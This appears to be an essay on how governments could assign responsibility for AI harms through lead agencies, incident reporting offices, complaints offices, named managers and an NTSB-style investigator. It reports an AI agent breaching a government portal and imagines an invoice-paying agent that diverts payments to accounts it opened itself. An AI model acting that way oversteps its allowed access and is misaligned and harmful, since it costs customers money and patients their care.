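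An AI law could create a default duty by giving a lead agency three days to act on a report of harm, and letting it hand the case over only after another agency had accepted it in writing. In the volunteer's dilemma, every agency can wait because none has to act first. A default duty requires the lead agency to act first, and makes it harder for an agency to refer a case elsewhere and close its file, as happened in Southport.

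Canada's experience also shows how a default duty can fail. Federal officials interpreted the principle so narrowly that it helped few children, until a human rights tribunal ruled against them in 2016. They then approved millions of products and services, but by 2024 a large backlog of requests had built up. An agency with a default duty needs money to handle the cases that other agencies refuse.

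Naming a lead agency can also make the others careless. In the example with the three agencies, each misses 30% of dangers and all may wait when they do notice one, so about 15% of dangers go unaddressed. A lead agency that acted on every alert would cut this to 2.7% if the other two kept looking. If they stopped looking, the figure would rise to 30%, which is worse than having no lead. The law should therefore require the other agencies to keep looking for dangers and to tell the lead about them.

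The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Department of Homeland Security the lead agency in AI emergencies. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could order companies to deal with an AI system that threatened a catastrophe, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had used export controls against AI models only a month earlier, so the bill would at least settle which department acts first. But the bill wouldn't require Homeland Security to consider ordering a shutdown, so the department would break no rule if it did nothing.

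### Agreements and joint rules

Freeman and Rossi group the tools for coordinating agencies into three kinds: requirements to consult or obtain consent, formal agreements, and joint policymaking. In an example of joint policymaking, the American agency responsible for vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions and the one responsible for their fuel economy issued matching standards in a single rule in 2010. Emissions and fuel economy depended on the same engines, and the rule let carmakers meet both standards with one fleet. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended reforms to joint rulemaking, agreements and consultation. British regulators could set a joint rule on how long a hospital must keep its chatbot's conversations, instead of leaving it with conflicting demands to delete and keep them.

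Many such arrangements are voluntary. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, agencies start most joint policymaking without a requirement from Congress or the president, so they can presumably also stop. The British regulators' forum has the same weakness.

British financial law requires the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to coordinate, and lets the PRA veto an FCA action that could make a bank collapse in a disorderly way. The veto settles disputes in which one regulator wants to act and the other objects, but it does not help when neither wants to take a case. An agreement between agencies about AI would also need a named official to assign any case still unclaimed after a set deadline.

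The longest record of attempts to fix programmes split among agencies comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), its sixteenth on duplication, overlap and fragmentation, added 97 proposals for Congress and federal agencies, bringing the number still open to 610. One proposal would have the FBI lead a government-wide strategy against scams, because 13 agencies work to prevent them, according to Government Executive (2026).

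By March 2026, agencies had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of GAO's recommendations in this series, or 77%. GAO credits these changes with about $774 billion in financial benefits, a figure officials called a "rough estimate", according to Government Executive. The 77% suggests that agencies will often change an arrangement when an auditor keeps asking, though it includes recommendations they only partly addressed, and the financial benefits are a poor measure of harm prevented. But in 2005, GAO counted 71 agreements among American food safety agencies and found that the agencies kept poor track of them and didn't always carry them out.

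Coordination can blur responsibility. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warned that laws requiring agencies to coordinate "may muddy lines of executive accountability" and insulate agencies from the president. If a medicines regulator and a data regulator must both approve a decision, each can blame the other for it. A joint rule that states which regulator will enforce each part would reduce this risk.

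### One place for incident reports

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines breached a portal run by Services Australia, the national social services agency, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). OpenAI learned of the breach in August. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a general inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays within the Australian government too.

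A single reporting office could have shortened the last part of this delay, but not the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. The company would report once, and the office would have to forward the report within a fixed time to every agency whose mandate might cover it and get each one to confirm receipt.

Cybersecurity shows the need to assign responsibility before harm occurs. In 2023, the US government counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. A 2022 law requires an agency that receives a report to share it with the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 24 hours, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rules that would make companies report to it. Congress now has similar proposals for AI. A House Republican introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make developers report serious incidents to the federal government, according to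 PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). A Senate bill on tracking such incidents, listed in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), followed in July.

Relying on one office to receive reports also means that every agency misses any report the office loses. Software could reduce this risk by automatically copying each report to at least two agencies.

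A duty to pass reports on may also discourage people from admitting near misses. The United States has addressed this problem in aviation since 1976 by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports and remove names before sharing them. The regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. An AI reporting office could remove names from reports of near misses but pass on full details when someone has been harmed.

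Agencies may fail to act even when they receive plenty of reports. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators partly blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to review data and to act on recommendations to move helicopters away from the airport (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

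### One office for complaints

Under the EU's rules, the right authority for a complaint can depend on which model an AI system uses. Companies usually know which model they are using, but a patient or job applicant may not. A complaints office would accept any complaint about an AI system, find the body with the mandate, and keep the file open until that body reached a decision. If two bodies each said the case belonged to the other, the office would choose between them. If no body had a mandate, the office would report the gap to parliament.

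The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has done part of this job since 2011. It forwards complaints to the financial company concerned, generally expects an answer within 15 days and refers some cases to other regulators. It has recently received more than a million complaints a year, so routing complaints on a large scale is practical, but this doesn't mean that the receiving regulators solve the underlying problems. The bureau is also vulnerable to a hostile government. In 2025, the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

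Such an office would pass the naming test for the daughter of the man on warfarin, even though four regulators share responsibility for the case. It would not help people who never suspect that software harmed them, such as women whom a recruitment tool ranked too low. Regulators would have to find those cases through their own testing.

### A named manager in each company

A regulator may know which company to question but still find that a committee approved the AI system and no individual was responsible for the decision. Since 2016, British banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

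A computer failure at the bank TSB closely parallels what can happen in an AI supply chain. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new platform run by another company in its group. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that the supplier was ready. A hospital manager with a similar duty could not rely only on an AI developer's assurance that an update was safe.

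Evidence that the rules change behaviour is weaker. In a 2020 evaluation, nearly all the banks and insurers that the regulator surveyed said the effect was positive, but they were answering their own supervisor. Penalties under the regime have also been rare.

Naming a responsible person in advance fails when a company chooses someone too junior. A named nurse or compliance officer could take the blame for a system that only the chief executive could switch off. The law should require the named person to have the authority and budget to suspend the system. It should also cover the model developer, because a hospital manager can't order a company abroad to keep its records.

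### An investigator that does not punish

Regulators and companies both have reasons to avoid finding that they caused a disaster. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) exists to find the causes of accidents without either conflict of interest. Congress created it in 1967 as an independent agency inside the Department of Transportation. The department regulates transport, so its own mistakes may come to light after an accident. Congress moved the NTSB out of the department in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other" federal agency, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

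The NTSB's investigators can enter an accident site, test wreckage and subpoena records. Their work takes priority over other federal investigations unless the attorney general decides that someone may have caused the accident deliberately. The board can't fine a company for causing an accident. People suing for damages can use its factual findings as evidence, but not its conclusions about the cause. Regulators, prosecutors and courts handle punishment and compensation separately.

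In January 2024, a panel came off a Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory staff. It also listed the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing factor, a finding that would have required the FAA to criticise itself if it had run the investigation.

The board can only recommend changes. Staff record each recipient's answer in a public database, and the board classifies the answer as unacceptable if the recipient disagrees, offers an alternative that wouldn't solve the problem, or takes too long. The Transportation Secretary must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department.

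The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. As the board's 2025 figures show, this rate overstates compliance because it excludes recommendations that are still open, including those a regulator has resisted for years.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
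| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| All federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The highway regulator scored five out of five on closed recommendations, but 62 other recommendations remained open with answers that the board had rejected.

The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft, several times over two decades, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The board's chair said the system could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the 2025 collision near Washington, and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. By September 2026, the FAA had still not agreed to require it, and Shepardson reports that the board rejected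 the agency's responses to 11 of its 33 post-crash recommendations. A bill to require the system had fallen one vote short in the House. An investigator can show who is refusing to act, but others have to use that information.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

The United States has tried a weaker version for cybersecurity. In 2021, President Biden ordered review boards modelled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board had part-time members from government and industry and no subpoena power. Like any board that rests on an executive order, it also depended on the continued support of presidents. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

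In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a statutory Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to Johnson, its five members would need Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. It could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, and gaps in federal oversight, but would not assign legal fault. Developers currently control most aspects of such investigations, including the scope and timing of work by outside evaluators such as METR.

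Two months later, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill's scope is narrow. A hospital chatbot that gave bad advice wouldn't qualify, because it didn't attack anything. The board would also coordinate with the commerce secretary, whose department has itself restricted AI models, so the board might be less independent than the NTSB.

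Some legislators doubt that new law is necessary. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats wanted new safeguards, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) also reports that members suggested current legislation might be enough. This is a reasonable objection to new penalties, but a weaker objection to an investigator, since existing laws don't give any federal body the job of explaining AI failures.

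A full report on an AI attack could teach others how to repeat it, and developers would object to revealing how they train their models. Aviation investigators face a milder form of this problem. U.S. law bars the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from releasing cockpit recordings, so the agency publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI investigator could examine a model in a secure room and publish the cause without describing the method of attack. But a developer might claim that embarrassing details are too dangerous to publish, so the investigator should make the final decision about what to leave out.

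The people who best understand a frontier model tend to work for the company that built it. The NTSB has the same problem with aircraft, and lets manufacturers' engineers help gather facts while its own staff write the analysis. An AI board could use this arrangement only if it had enough experts of its own to notice when a company's answer was misleading. Even the NTSB has trouble filling its top posts. In August 2026, its five-member board was about to fall to three members (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*).

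The lack of a physical wreck would be less of an obstacle to investigating AI harms than it seems, because transport investigators already depend on data. In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) completed work on recordings from 529 devices. After a streetcar derailed near Boston in October 2024, the board could not explain why the operator had run through a signal and exceeded the speed limit, because the streetcar had no onboard cameras. The operator's employer began installing cameras the following April.

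An AI model can be easier to study than a wreck if the developer keeps an exact copy, because investigators can run it again. They may need many runs to see a fault. If the fault occurs in one run out of 500, they would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Investigators can't run this test if the developer has replaced the model and deleted its logs.

England already has a body of this kind for healthcare, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients without assigning blame and can protect what witnesses tell it. In 2025, however, ministers accepted a recommendation to move its work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the hospital inspectorate. Even as a separate branch of the CQC, it would have to investigate its parent organisation's failures, the conflict that Congress removed in 1974.

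### One incident at a bank and a hospital

Suppose a British company sells an AI agent, built on another firm's model, that checks and pays invoices. A bank offers the agent to small businesses, and a hospital uses it to pay suppliers. After an update to the model, the agent starts treating genuine invoices as fraud and moves the money to accounts it has opened elsewhere. The bank's customers lose £3 million. An unpaid supplier stops delivering to the hospital, and patients miss dialysis.

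A bank might not immediately notice a rogue AI agent. Several American banks say they can't tell whether an agent is rogue or accessing data for a customer, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026).

*NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) recommends considering each function separately when judging how agencies share authority. The table does this for the invoice agent under current British arrangements.

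| Task | Owner | Fallback owner |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | FCA for the bank, the health service's incident system for the hospital | Information Commissioner's Office, if personal data leaked |
| Preserve evidence | **Nobody, for the model and its developer's logs** | A court, once someone brings a claim |
| Order a halt | FCA at the bank, CQC at the hospital | The developer, voluntarily |
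| Investigate | FCA for the bank, HSSIB for the hospital | Police, if they suspect a crime |
| Compensate | The bank and the hospital | Financial ombudsman or the courts |
| Report to Parliament | **Nobody, for the incident as a whole** | A parliamentary committee, if it decides to ask |

The two cells in bold are the most likely to stay empty. The FCA can demand the bank's records, but it generally has no authority over the firm that built the model, which might replace the faulty version within days to fix the problem. The FCA could explain the missing money to Parliament, and the health secretary could explain the missed dialysis, but neither would have to explain how one agent caused both.

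| Device | How it could preserve the evidence | How it could produce a report to Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Orders the developer to keep the model and logs | Must give one account of the whole incident |
| Agreement or joint rule | Bars banks and hospitals from buying agents whose developers don't keep records | States which regulator will write the account |
| Single reporting office | Sends the developer a notice to keep records as soon as a report arrives | Publishes each incident and the agencies' responses |
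| Complaints office | Collects messages and statements from customers and patients | Lists complaints that no agency would take |
| Named manager | Must stop routine deletion at the developer | Can appear as a witness |
| Independent investigator | Takes its own copy of the model and logs | Publishes the causes and tracks what agencies do about them |

Some of these entries are much weaker than others. Customers' messages can't replace the model's logs, and a witness from the developer can't explain why the regulators were slow. Only the lead agency and the investigator could fill both cells completely, and only if Parliament gave them power over companies that neither the FCA nor the CQC regulates. Preserving evidence is more urgent than reporting to Parliament, which can wait a month, because an overwritten model can't be recovered. A law passed in advance could require any developer that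 learns of a serious incident to keep the model version, its instructions and its logs until the lead agency releases them.
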